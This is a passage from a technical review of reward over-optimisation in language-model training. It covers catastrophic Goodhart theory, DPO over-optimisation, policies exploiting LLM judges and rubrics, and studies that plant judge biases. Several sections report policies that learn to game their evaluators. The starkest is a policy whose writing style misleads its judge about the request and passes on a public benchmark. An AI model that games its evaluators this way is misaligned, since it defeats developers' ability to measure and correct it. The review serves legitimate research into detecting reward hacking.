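This is positive for any correlation as long as quality varies more than error, because $c$ can't be lower than $-\sigma_Q\sigma_E$. If error varies more and $c$ is negative enough, quality falls from the start as the score rises. When quality and error are jointly normal, expected quality is a straight line in the score, so no such model can produce a rise followed by a fall.

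Selecting for higher scores can lower average quality when an evaluator's errors are larger for some responses than for others. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes an evaluator that scores very good and very bad responses exactly but makes large random errors on ordinary ones. In its example, quality has a standard deviation of 1, and errors on responses within one standard deviation of the mean have a standard deviation of 2. The evaluator is unbiased at every level of quality. But by direct calculation, average quality is about 0.74 among responses that score above 1 and about 0.34 among those that score above 3, because nearly all the highest scores belong to ordinary responses with large positive errors.

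Quality also falls when raising the score uses up something a good response needs. The cook's reply is limited to 120 words, so every remark about never learning to read leaves fewer words for the salt beef.

Heavy-tailed errors, where the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential, pose a different danger. Kwa and colleagues prove that if a reward is heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. Suppose the chance of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^3$. Changing 1% of responses so that their rewards exceed 1,000 raises the average by at least 10 and adds about 0.15 nats of KL divergence. Changing 0.01% so that their rewards exceed 100,000 raises the average by at least as much and adds only about 0.0024 nats. A penalty on KL divergence therefore does little to offset the gain in reward.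 If the extreme rewards are all error, average quality barely changes, because nearly every response is the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

Tests on an open reward model found little sign of heavy tails. Its scores for 16,000 responses by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, and a search for text with extreme rewards turned up only very improbable strings. Using the best of these strings in 1% of responses would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it doesn't rule out heavy tails. Bounded scores can't have heavy tails, and most scores from rubrics, graded scales and pass-or-fail checks are bounded. For these evaluators, the more likely problem is that optimisation makes a false pass common.

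*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises earlier theoretical results in which optimisation stays useful if quality has a heavier tail than the score's error, but becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail grows heavier. Majka and El-Mhamdi add a case in which large errors go with low quality. Optimisation then drives expected quality to its minimum, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail, so developers can't judge how safe a score is from its error's tail alone.

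Light-tailed, independent errors would have prevented the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depended on quality, perhaps because the features that fooled the reward models also made responses worse. They leave open the possibility that Gao and colleagues' reward models had heavier tails than the open reward models.

### Measured curves

Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models, now very old. Their large fixed reward model, with 6 billion parameters, supplied the labels for the proxies, which had between 3 million and 3 billion. They described the large model's score with two formulas, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence:

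$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

These coefficients are fitted to each experiment, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in DPO. For best-of-$n$, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the downward bend, the $\beta$ term, to extremal Goodhart. This term shrank steadily as the proxy grew. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula using runs with up to 1,000 samples, and its predictions held for up to 60,000.

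Some of their other findings were less expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence. A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence without raising quality, so it acted only like stopping training early. They warned that the KL penalty result might depend on their settings.

Their experiments left no clear rule for the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* supplies one, using a reference model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. If $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

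$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

Moving further from the starting model helps while the divergence $K$ is smaller than $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Beyond that point, there is too little data to guide further movement, which risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes. The safe divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range in the experiments, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by about 40%. Growth in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted the peak gains far better than growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, even when a third of the labels were wrong. The experiments selected or reweighted samples from a fixed policy, so they don't show that the law holds when the policy itself is being trained.

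Training against LLM judges produces the same rise and fall. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments with short stories, a policy trained against a specially trained reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 from the reference judge, then dropped to 501 by step 460. A policy trained against the off-the-shelf version of the judge had a lower peak but stood at 542 at that step, so the better judge led to a slightly worse policy when training ran too long. When the judges answered directly instead of reasoning first, the policy trained against the specially trained judge stayed ahead throughout.

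Retraining the reward model on fresh responses helps up to a point. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that over-optimisation shrank with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and the problem never disappeared. Gao and colleagues had predicted these diminishing returns. In their formula, splitting the same total distance into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final quality, so going from three rounds to nine helps only as much as going from one to three.

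### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it over-optimises too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which apply other loss functions to the same kind of preference pairs. The team trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven values of $\beta$ for each method. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

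For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. In runs that allowed a large divergence, the best model often appeared after a quarter of a pass through the data. The smallest model began to decline almost at once, while the largest held up better, especially with IPO. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted them about equally well.

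People labelled the preference pairs in this dataset, so there were no automated evaluator's errors to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the pairs, which constrain only the responses they contain. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, equally likely at the start, and the data contains two pairs, one in which the first response is preferred to the second and one in which the second is preferred to the first. The DPO loss is lowest whenever these two responses are equally likely. A policy can achieve this by giving each of them half the probability, or by giving each the same tiny probability and nearly all the rest to the third response, which nobody has rated. In a small simulation, models trained on a single pair shifted a substantial part of their probability to sequences outside that pair.

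The usual training statistics don't show when a model is being over-optimised. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relationship between win rates and either the loss or the accuracy with which a model ranked the preference pairs. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls the loss on held-out pairs an unreliable signal for when to stop training. It traces over-optimisation to DPO treating the reward implied by the pairs as exact. DPO therefore favours a response that looks very slightly better than another, even when the evidence for it is much weaker.

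When a developer uses $\beta$ to control divergence, it is safer to measure the divergence than to infer it from $\beta$. A smaller $\beta$ weakens the penalty on divergence, so the ideal solution moves further, but a real run may not. In experiments with a fixed learning rate, *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) found that divergence peaked at a $\beta$ of about 0.0025 to 0.003 and was lower on both sides. Those values are far below the usual 0.03 to 0.1, where lowering $\beta$ should still move the policy further.

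### Which errors training exploits

An evaluator may have many flaws, but a policy can learn to exploit only those its own responses happen to trigger. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used this to predict which flaw a policy would exploit first. For each pattern of bad answer, they multiplied the policy's propensity (the share of its responses that show the pattern) by the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. They call the product exposure. With 256 responses per training step, a pattern that appears in 3% of responses and that the judge wrongly accepts half the time receives about four undeserved rewards per step.

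The policy was a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained with GRPO on maths problems. A judge compared each answer with the correct one, and its verdict was the only reward. Lyu and colleagues measured each judge's false-positive rate by submitting each of 14 patterns, such as meaningless characters or a bare claim to be right, as the answer to 471 problems.

The untrained policy produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues planted them by fine-tuning three starting policies on data in which each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated the shares so that every pattern had each share once. This varied the policy's propensity to produce each pattern while the judge's flaws stayed the same. The 36 main runs used seven judges and included three control runs with nothing planted. A hidden rule-based checker identified wrong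 answers that the judge had accepted.

Exploitation took hold in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern to spread was the one with the highest exposure, the product of false-positive rate and propensity. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 runs and the highest propensity in 2, and in 5 runs it had neither. Exposure also predicted timing, with exploitation taking about half as long to start when exposure was twice as high.

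Exposure's advantage over false-positive rate is smaller when the question is which patterns get exploited at all. Across 24 of the runs, Lyu and colleagues measured how well each number separated exploited patterns from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Exposure scored 0.974 and false-positive rate alone scored 0.937. A judge's false-positive rates are thus a fair guide to which patterns might be exploited, but are less useful for predicting which will be exploited first. A judge with higher ordinary accuracy can also be exploited more often. One judge, fine-tuned from another, had an accuracy of 0.979 against its parent's 0.933, yet policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the parent in only one.

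Every case of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. None occurred on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. GRPO explains much of this, because it compares each reward with the others in its group. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight, each accepted response gets an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

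An exploit gets a weight of 2.47 if it is the only accepted response in its group, and 0.35 if six others are also accepted. On average, an accepted exploit carried about 2.6 times as much weight on hard problems as on easy ones. To become more common, a pattern must also be accepted more often than the policy's ordinary answers, and the judges already accepted most of those on easy problems. The two sets of problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

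Exposure predicts only which pattern is exploited first. Once one pattern fills most of a group, another can gain only if the judge accepts it more often, so a pattern with a higher false-positive rate sometimes took over later. In four repeat runs with a single pattern blocked by rule, a different one was exploited every time, and predictions of which one, recorded beforehand, were correct in three. When the blocked pattern was the one that had originally taken over, blocking it delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps.

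These results all come from one small policy, and the planted patterns made up about a quarter of its fine-tuning data in the main runs. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted just two patterns, together making up 3% to 3.8% of the data, and exposure correctly identified the first exploit every time. The control runs showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The experiments therefore give much stronger evidence for the mechanism than for how often it operates without planted patterns.

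### What exposure suggests for preference pairs

Lyu and colleagues tested only GRPO, so applying their result to preference pairs is an inference. Suppose a developer samples four replies to each of 5,000 prompts, or 20,000 in all. The cook needlessly mentions his illiteracy in 10% of them, and the judge wrongly passes 30% of those replies. Another fault appears in 0.1% of replies, and the judge wrongly passes 90% of those. The judge therefore wrongly passes 600 replies with the first fault and 18 with the second. The second fault would seem more serious from the judge's error rates alone, but the first has far more chances to enter the chosen replies.

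Prompts that the starting policy handles badly probably supply a disproportionate share of the wrong labels. If three of the four replies fail and the judge wrongly passes the fourth, that one becomes the chosen reply. If two of the other replies were good, they might beat it or tie with it.

The analogy is weaker for a fixed set of pairs, because a successful exploit can't lead to further rewards. Repeated rounds of DPO allow this, so a fault too rare to matter in the first round could matter in a later one if the judge nearly always passes it and the policy has begun to produce it more often.

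## Experiments that check the training evaluator against a stronger one

Researchers who train models with rubrics and LLM judges now use much the same design as Gao and colleagues did with reward models. The policy trains on scores from a cheap judge. At intervals, the researchers sample its responses to held-out prompts and have a reference evaluator grade them as well. If the training judge's scores keep rising after the reference evaluator's have levelled off or begun to fall, the policy is probably exploiting the training judge, which most of this literature calls reward hacking.

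For the ship's cook, the developer could keep a hundred questions out of training and, after every round, have a stronger judge or a few readers regrade his answers to them.

### Why a fixed bias can't separate the curves

Two evaluators rarely agree on the level of a score, and a gap between them proves little by itself. A lenient judge passes more responses than a strict one at every stage of training. To see what a stable bias can and can't do, rearrange the earlier formula for the pass rate that an imperfect evaluator reports when the true rate is $\theta$:

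$$\hat{p} = \text{FPR} + (1 - \text{FNR} - \text{FPR})\,\theta$$

If the two error rates stay the same throughout training, the reported pass rate is a linear function of the true pass rate $\theta$, and it increases with $\theta$ for any evaluator that does better than chance. The rates reported by two such evaluators must therefore rise and fall together. For example, if a judge has a false-positive rate of 30% and a false-negative rate of 10%, its reported pass rate rises from 54% to 66% when the true rate rises from 40% to 60%. Both reported rates are too high, and the reported improvement is 12 percentage points instead of 20.

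If one evaluator's scores rise during training while the other's fall, the error rates of at least one evaluator have changed along with the policy. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, make a similar argument about constant offsets and therefore don't interpret the size of the gap between the scores. They add that the test can't rule out changes in the reference judge's own errors as the policy changes. If responses grow longer during training and the reference judge unfairly penalizes long answers, its scores could fall while quality holds steady.

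*SeekJudge* (2026) compares reward models for agents that operate a computer, using a rule-based test of whether the agent completed the task as the reference. Its results include both a harmless gap and a real divergence. One reward model's pass rate was 16.9 points below the test's at the start of training and 13.9 points below at the end, so the gap was large but hardly changed. Another reward model's pass rate rose 25 points more than the test's did.

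### A weak judge and a strong judge with the same rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues carried out the most detailed experiment of this kind in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they did one training run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with the stronger gpt-oss-120b. The reference evaluator was a panel of three frontier models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every judge received the same grading prompt.

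Before training, they compared both judges with the panel's majority verdict on responses from the untrained model:

| Training judge | Agreement, medicine | Wrongly passed | Agreement, science | Wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b (strong) | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |

The wrongly passed figures are shares of all verdicts, so they are lower than the false-positive rates.

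To follow exploitation during training, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the credit that the policy had newly gained. In each window of training, they took the criteria that the training judge had begun to mark as met, and counted how many of them all three panel models rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{newly credited criteria}}$$

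With the weak judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The definition probably misses some undeserved credit because it requires all three panel models to reject a criterion.

Before training, the panel passed only about a quarter of the medical criteria, so the weak judge's wrong passes, at 10.3% of all verdicts, already made up more than a third of its passes. The 39% rate at the first checkpoint is therefore roughly the judge's ordinary error, and training added the rise to 65%. In science, the same calculation gives about 43%, well below the 63% measured at the first checkpoint, so exploitation there may have begun almost at once.

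The policies didn't get worse overall when the panel scored them against the rubrics. In the weak medical run, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score was still rising at the last checkpoint. The policy kept most of its early gain, but a developer relying on the training judge would have thought it was still improving in the second half of the run, after actual progress had stopped. In medicine, larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters scored higher with the panel, but their exploitation rates rose by about the same 25 points.

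Two further checks support the panel. The first used GPT-4.1 to grade answers to 1,000 questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The score of the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score.

In the other check, medical and science experts labelled about 3,200 criteria per subject as passed or failed. Mahmoud and colleagues scored each judge by its average F1 over the two labels. The panel models and the strong training judge all scored between 79 and 82. The weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, only about four and six points behind the strong one, yet the exploitation rate rose in training with the weak judge and stayed flat with the strong one. However, the experts labelled answers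 by older GPT-4 models, so the check doesn't show how well the panel grades responses from a model trained to score well with a judge.

### The kinds of grading error

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write a one-sentence diagnosis of each undeserved credit, and a smaller model sorted the diagnoses. They fell mainly into three groups, which are easy to picture with a rubric for the cook's advice on salt beef:

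- **Partial credit for a compound criterion.** The rubric asks him to say how long to soak the beef and why. He gives only the time, and the judge passes him.
- **Implied content treated as stated.** The rubric requires him to say that the water must be changed. He says "soak it well", and the judge fills in the rest.
- **Loose matching of topic.** The rubric asks for overnight soaking. He talks knowledgeably about brine, and the judge accepts the related subject in place of the required fact.

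Splitting compound criteria removes much of the opportunity for partial credit. Implied content is harder to handle when the policy plays a character. A medical answer should state a warning outright, so the judge should require an explicit statement. But the cook shows that he can't read by the way he talks, and a judge that passed only explicit statements would lead the policy to have him announce again that he never learned to read.

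### A warning sign that needs no second judge

Grading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a signal inside the policy. They put the rubric $C$ into the policy's own prompt and sampled a response $y$ to the question $x$. They then compared how probable the policy found that response with the rubric and without it:

$$\Delta = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, C)$$

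The self-internalisation gap, $\Delta$, averaged over samples, is essentially minus the KL divergence between the policy's output distributions with and without the criteria. As the policy learns to meet the criteria without being given them, $\Delta$ rises towards zero. If it instead learns tricks that only satisfy the judge, $\Delta$ should stop rising, because the policy wouldn't use those tricks when given the criteria.

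Across the four runs, the correlation between $\Delta$ and the panel's score was 0.91 to 0.97. Both peaked at step 250 in the weak medical run and at step 200 for the 14-billion-parameter policy. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest $\Delta$ lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for choosing by the training judge. The loss from following the training judge was therefore small in these runs, but a developer who did so would also have run the useless steps.

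The signal depends on the policy writing well when it sees the rubric, as it did here. In medicine, the panel gave responses written with the rubric an average of 0.81. Even the untrained model scored 0.75 when shown the criteria, about twice what any amount of training achieved without them. A small model that can't follow a long persona description might give a much less useful signal. And because $\Delta$ measures progress towards the rubric, it can't show whether the rubric rewards the wrong thing.

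### When the reference judges don't see the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues found this problem in the medical policy trained with the strong judge. They had the panel of three models compare its responses with the untrained model's. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When the panel instead rated completeness, accuracy, conciseness, relevance, safety and overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts.

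Training with a stronger judge reduced the drop in overall quality but didn't eliminate it. On a seven-point scale, quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The exploitation rate couldn't have shown these drops, because it counts only mistakes in applying the rubric, and the strong judge applied the rubric fairly well.

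How general the reversal is depends on the subject and on who judges. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated the comparison with Qwen3-4B and two rubric-free judges from different families. The figures are how often each preferred the untrained model:

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
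| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

On writing tasks, training on rubrics clearly helped by both judges' standards. On science tasks, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the choice of reference judge, which is a good reason not to rely on a single one.

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports gains from training a system that looks up documents and answers questions from them. The gains remained when two judges without access to the training rubric each rated the answers from 1 to 10. At least one of these judges came from a different model family than the training judge. Both had a correct answer for comparison, so an answer's length or manner was less likely to raise its score.

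### Judges trained to imitate the reference

GPT-4o-mini and gpt-oss-120b differ in almost everything, so comparing them can't show which property of the stronger judge makes the difference. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) controlled for these differences by building their own training judges. They had gpt-oss-120b, their gold standard, score about 164,000 responses on a scale of 0 to 9, then fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce the scores.

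Some of these judges output only a number. Others learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, then to match its scores through reinforcement learning. After training, the two types agreed with gpt-oss-120b about equally well on a fixed test set. Liu and colleagues then used each judge to train three small policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, while gpt-oss-120b graded the policies' responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

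Whatever the judge, its own score usually ended close to the maximum of 9. But agreement on the fixed test did not predict what gpt-oss-120b would make of the resulting policies. The agreement figures here are Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100:

| Training judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Did gpt-oss-120b's score stay high? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | No |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics | 89.7 | No |
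| 4B, reasoning without imitation | 85.1 | No |
| 4B, reasoning learned by imitation | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning learned by imitation | 89.3 | Yes |

With score-only judges, the gold-standard score rose and then collapsed. A larger judge delayed the collapse and raised the peak. Neither a KL penalty nor a rubric that gpt-oss-120b itself wrote for each prompt prevented the collapse.

The gold-standard scores of the policies trained with the imitating judges rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then quickly. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 responses from one Llama-3.1-8B policy, and none did what the user asked. The policy had found a way of writing that misled the judge about both the request and the quality of the response. The judge's instructions already said to treat responses crafted to win a high score as very poor. Even after Liu and colleagues added rules aimed at this behaviour,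 gpt-oss-120b failed to recognise it.

The deception also worked on a judge that had played no part in training. In Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. On the creative-writing questions, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6%, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 and just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared responses in pairs, scored 90.8% on those questions and 86.2% on the hard technical ones. But the deception didn't transfer everywhere. The first policy scored only 39.1% on the technical questions, and policies that started from the two Qwen models did less well on the benchmark.

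Imitating the reasoning seems to have been decisive, since reasoning judges trained on scores alone produced the ordinary collapse. Liu and colleagues conclude that training a judge on the reference's reasoning makes it more effective. Another possible reading is that a judge trained to reason like the reference, gpt-oss-120b, has plausibly picked up its blind spots too, so a policy that fools the judge will also fool the reference. In short-story experiments by Raychev and colleagues, judges that answered directly produced higher peaks, so these results don't establish whether reasoning judges are better or worse for training in general.

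If the two curves diverge, one of the evaluators has started to make different mistakes. If they rise together, the policy may be improving, or it may have learned to produce responses that both evaluators wrongly score highly. Here, only reading the responses distinguished these two cases. This also qualifies the reassuring result for the strong judge in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, because that judge was gpt-oss-120b. Their panel, which did not include gpt-oss-120b, rejected few of its new credits, but their runs stopped before step 500, and a policy might need longer to find what Liu and colleagues' policies found. Step counts from different set-ups are only loosely comparable.

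Some tasks can be checked against a reference that an answer's wording can't influence. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained small policies on problems with known answers, using only an LLM judge's verdict as the reward, and checked 200 held-out problems against the answers. In one setting, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91%, with no detectable rise in the accuracy of each policy's most probable answer. The accuracy of randomly sampled answers did rise, by 13 and 23 points in the two settings examined, because the samples had become more concentrated on the answers the policy already favoured. So even with known answers, a developer has to decide which improvement counts. For a persona, the nearest equivalent is a narrow factual check, such as whether the cook mentions anything invented after 1840.

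### Planting a known bias

In all these experiments, the training judge's flaws arose without the researchers adding them, and the researchers could only work out afterwards what the policy had exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added flaws deliberately. Their policy, Qwen3-4B, received a rubric score between 0 and 1 from a larger Qwen model, plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the larger model, given a second prompt, detected a particular habit. They used the rubric score without the bonus as the reference curve.

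Wang and colleagues tried four habits: using certain words, closing with polite or reassuring phrases, praising the response itself, and arranging it in a fixed format. They tested each one separately on medical questions from HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. They dated the start of exploitation to the step where the bonus had begun to separate the curves and the habit had become common among top-scoring responses. To find that step, they used 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most frequent result.

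The dates ranged from step 68 to step 478. To explain the spread, Wang and colleagues calculated an odds ratio over the first 60 steps. This is the odds of the habit among responses that did the task well, divided by its odds among those that didn't. If 20% of good responses and 10% of poor ones contain the habit, the odds are 0.25 and 0.11, and the ratio is 2.25. A ratio below 1 means the habit is more common in poor responses.

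| Tasks | Rewarded habit | Odds ratio | Exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Polite closing | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |

Within each set of tasks, exploitation tended to begin earlier when the ratio was higher. The proposed explanation is that training for real quality also reinforces any habit already found in good responses, so the policy soon produces that habit often enough to be rewarded for it. Under this explanation, habits associated with poor responses take longer to become common because those responses get lower rubric scores.

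Six runs are weak evidence for this, and the pattern is less consistent than Wang and colleagues suggest. When they repeated two of the runs with a bonus of 1.0, the format habit had the higher ratio (0.95, against 0.87 for certain words), yet exploitation of it began at step 262, not step 70. Those two runs used different tasks, so the ratio may be informative only between runs on the same task.

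The policy exploited neither a polite closing on VerInstruct nor a fixed format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that it produced these too rarely to discover the bonus, an explanation that fits the idea of exposure.

How fast a habit spread once exploitation had begun depended more on how easily the policy could produce it. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model for each habit, it produced certain words every time, polite closings 99% of the time and self-praise 95%, but the fixed format only 66%. Every other habit spread by at least 40 percentage points in the 100 steps after its exploitation began, but the format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of top-scoring responses, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. A larger bonus did make exploitation start earlier.

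For the cook, this suggests that the most worrying habits are those that are easy to write and already more common in good replies. A sailor's "aye" or a mention of the galley probably appears more often in the better samples, so a judge that overrates either would mislead training early. Overrating an elaborate rhyme scheme would be less risky.

The late exploits did the most harm. On HealthBench the untrained model scored 42.8, and training without a planted bias raised it to 47.4. Training with a bonus for polite closings or for certain words still raised the score slightly, to 43.2 and 44.4 respectively, but a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Such harm does not necessarily show up on other benchmarks. After training on VerInstruct with the self-praise bonus, the policy's score on an instruction-following test fell from 31.7 to 23.7, but it scored 10.5 on an earlier version of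 Arena-Hard, which an LLM judges, compared with 10.3 for the untrained model.

### Comparing the three designs

The experiment with planted biases gives the strongest causal evidence, because its runs differ only in which habit earns a bonus. In four of its six exploited runs, changing the thresholds moved the start of exploitation by at most 14 steps. But real judges seldom add half the quality scale to a score each time a single habit appears. The same model also produces the reference curve and awards the bonus, so any fault it already had counts as quality. Two of the researchers regraded responses from 24 points in training, and their scores differed from the model's by 0.095 on average. This suggests that the model's scores are at about the right level, though the sample is small.

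Liu and colleagues' design is better suited to comparing judges. Each judge had the same target and a known agreement with it, so a difference between policies can't come from one judge having been trained on a different idea of quality. However, their curves can't measure quality itself, because the target is defined as gpt-oss-120b's verdict. The most important finding came from reading the policies' outputs.

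Mahmoud and colleagues' runs are the closest to what a developer would do, because they use ready-made judges, ordinary rubrics and no planted flaw. They are therefore the best evidence that exploitation happens without being deliberately induced, and of how much credit it can account for. The researchers had the computing budget for only one run per setting, so nobody knows how much the 39% and 65% would vary between repeats.

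All three used online reinforcement learning with GRPO, so their rates and step numbers don't carry over to a single round of DPO on fixed pairs, but their method of checking does. After each round of sampling, a developer can have a reference evaluator regrade some of the chosen replies and count how often it rejects a criterion that the training judge counted in a reply's favor. If that share rises from one round to the next, the pairs are increasingly teaching the judge's mistakes. Reading a few dozen of the chosen replies would check for mistakes that both evaluators make.

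## Meeting the stated constraints while the response gets worse

Training against an evaluator that applies every criterion correctly can still make a policy's responses worse, because the criteria may leave out something that matters. A stronger judge would also have given full marks to the cook's recital, which never answered the question about salt beef.

A developer can distinguish incomplete criteria from grading error by having a person or a stronger judge regrade the responses against the same criteria. If the marks change, the evaluator misgraded the responses. If the marks stay the same and the responses are still poor, the criteria are incomplete, as with persona scores that count facts but don't measure realism. Criteria can also cover too few cases, so the policy learns those cases and little else.

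The selection model from earlier shows when an omission does harm. Let a response's quality be $Q = C + U$, where $C$ is how well it meets the stated constraints and $U$ is everything else that readers care about. An evaluator that makes no errors reports exactly $C$. If $C$ and $U$ are jointly normal, each extra point of score changes expected quality by

$$1 + \rho\,\frac{\sigma_U}{\sigma_C}$$

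where $\rho$ is the correlation between $C$ and $U$, and $\sigma_C$ and $\sigma_U$ are their standard deviations. If the two are unrelated, selecting on $C$ leaves $U$ alone and the whole gain is real. If $\rho$ is −0.5 and $U$ varies three times as much as $C$, each point of score costs half a point of quality.

A 120-word limit probably doesn't make a recipe much less useful to the cook. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) gives a more severe example, a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. Any normal recipe repeats "the" and "cream", so a response can hardly follow this rule and still be a good recipe. Many models prioritize the quality of the recipe, but training on constraints like this one tends to make models prioritize the rule instead.

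### IFEval and IFBench

The benchmark IFEval has 25 types of constraint, such as using a given keyword or meeting a length requirement, and a short Python function checks each one. By 2025, many leading models scored above 80% on it, including some with only 2 billion parameters. Developers had often trained their models for it. Nvidia, for example, made training data for one model by combining synthetic instructions with constraints from IFEval's list, according to the model's technical report.

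Pyatkin and colleagues therefore built IFBench, which has 58 new types of constraint, including one that requires twice as many statements as questions. They attached these to 300 unreleased prompts from real chatbot users, and people checked that each constraint suited its prompt. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50%.

Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting, but they also chose difficult constraints on purpose, so some of it must reflect difficulty. One of their training experiments gives cleaner evidence of overfitting because it kept the constraint types and changed only the numbers in them. For example, a policy might train on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and be tested on limits of 1 to 20. These policies consistently scored lower on IFEval than policies trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test range worked about as well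 as training on the test range alone, and often better. A policy trained only on a 120-word limit may therefore be less reliable at 60 words.

IFBench has since become a standard test itself. Ai2 (2026), which created it, reports that the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis added it to its Intelligence Index in 2025. This gives developers a reason to train for its 58 constraint types as they did for IFEval's 25, so a high score from a new model is weaker evidence of general skill than it was at first.

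Newer models still have trouble with some combinations of constraints. Goldstein and colleagues tested 17 models on document-writing tasks, and none scored above 0.85 on any set of tasks where every constraint applied to the whole document. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.71 on these tasks and Claude Fable 5 averaged 0.65. When each constraint applied to one section of an outline, the two models averaged 0.96 and 0.88, even though those tasks contained far more constraints in total. An LLM judge decided whether some of the constraints were met, so its mistakes may explain part of the shortfall.

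### What training on constraints gained and lost

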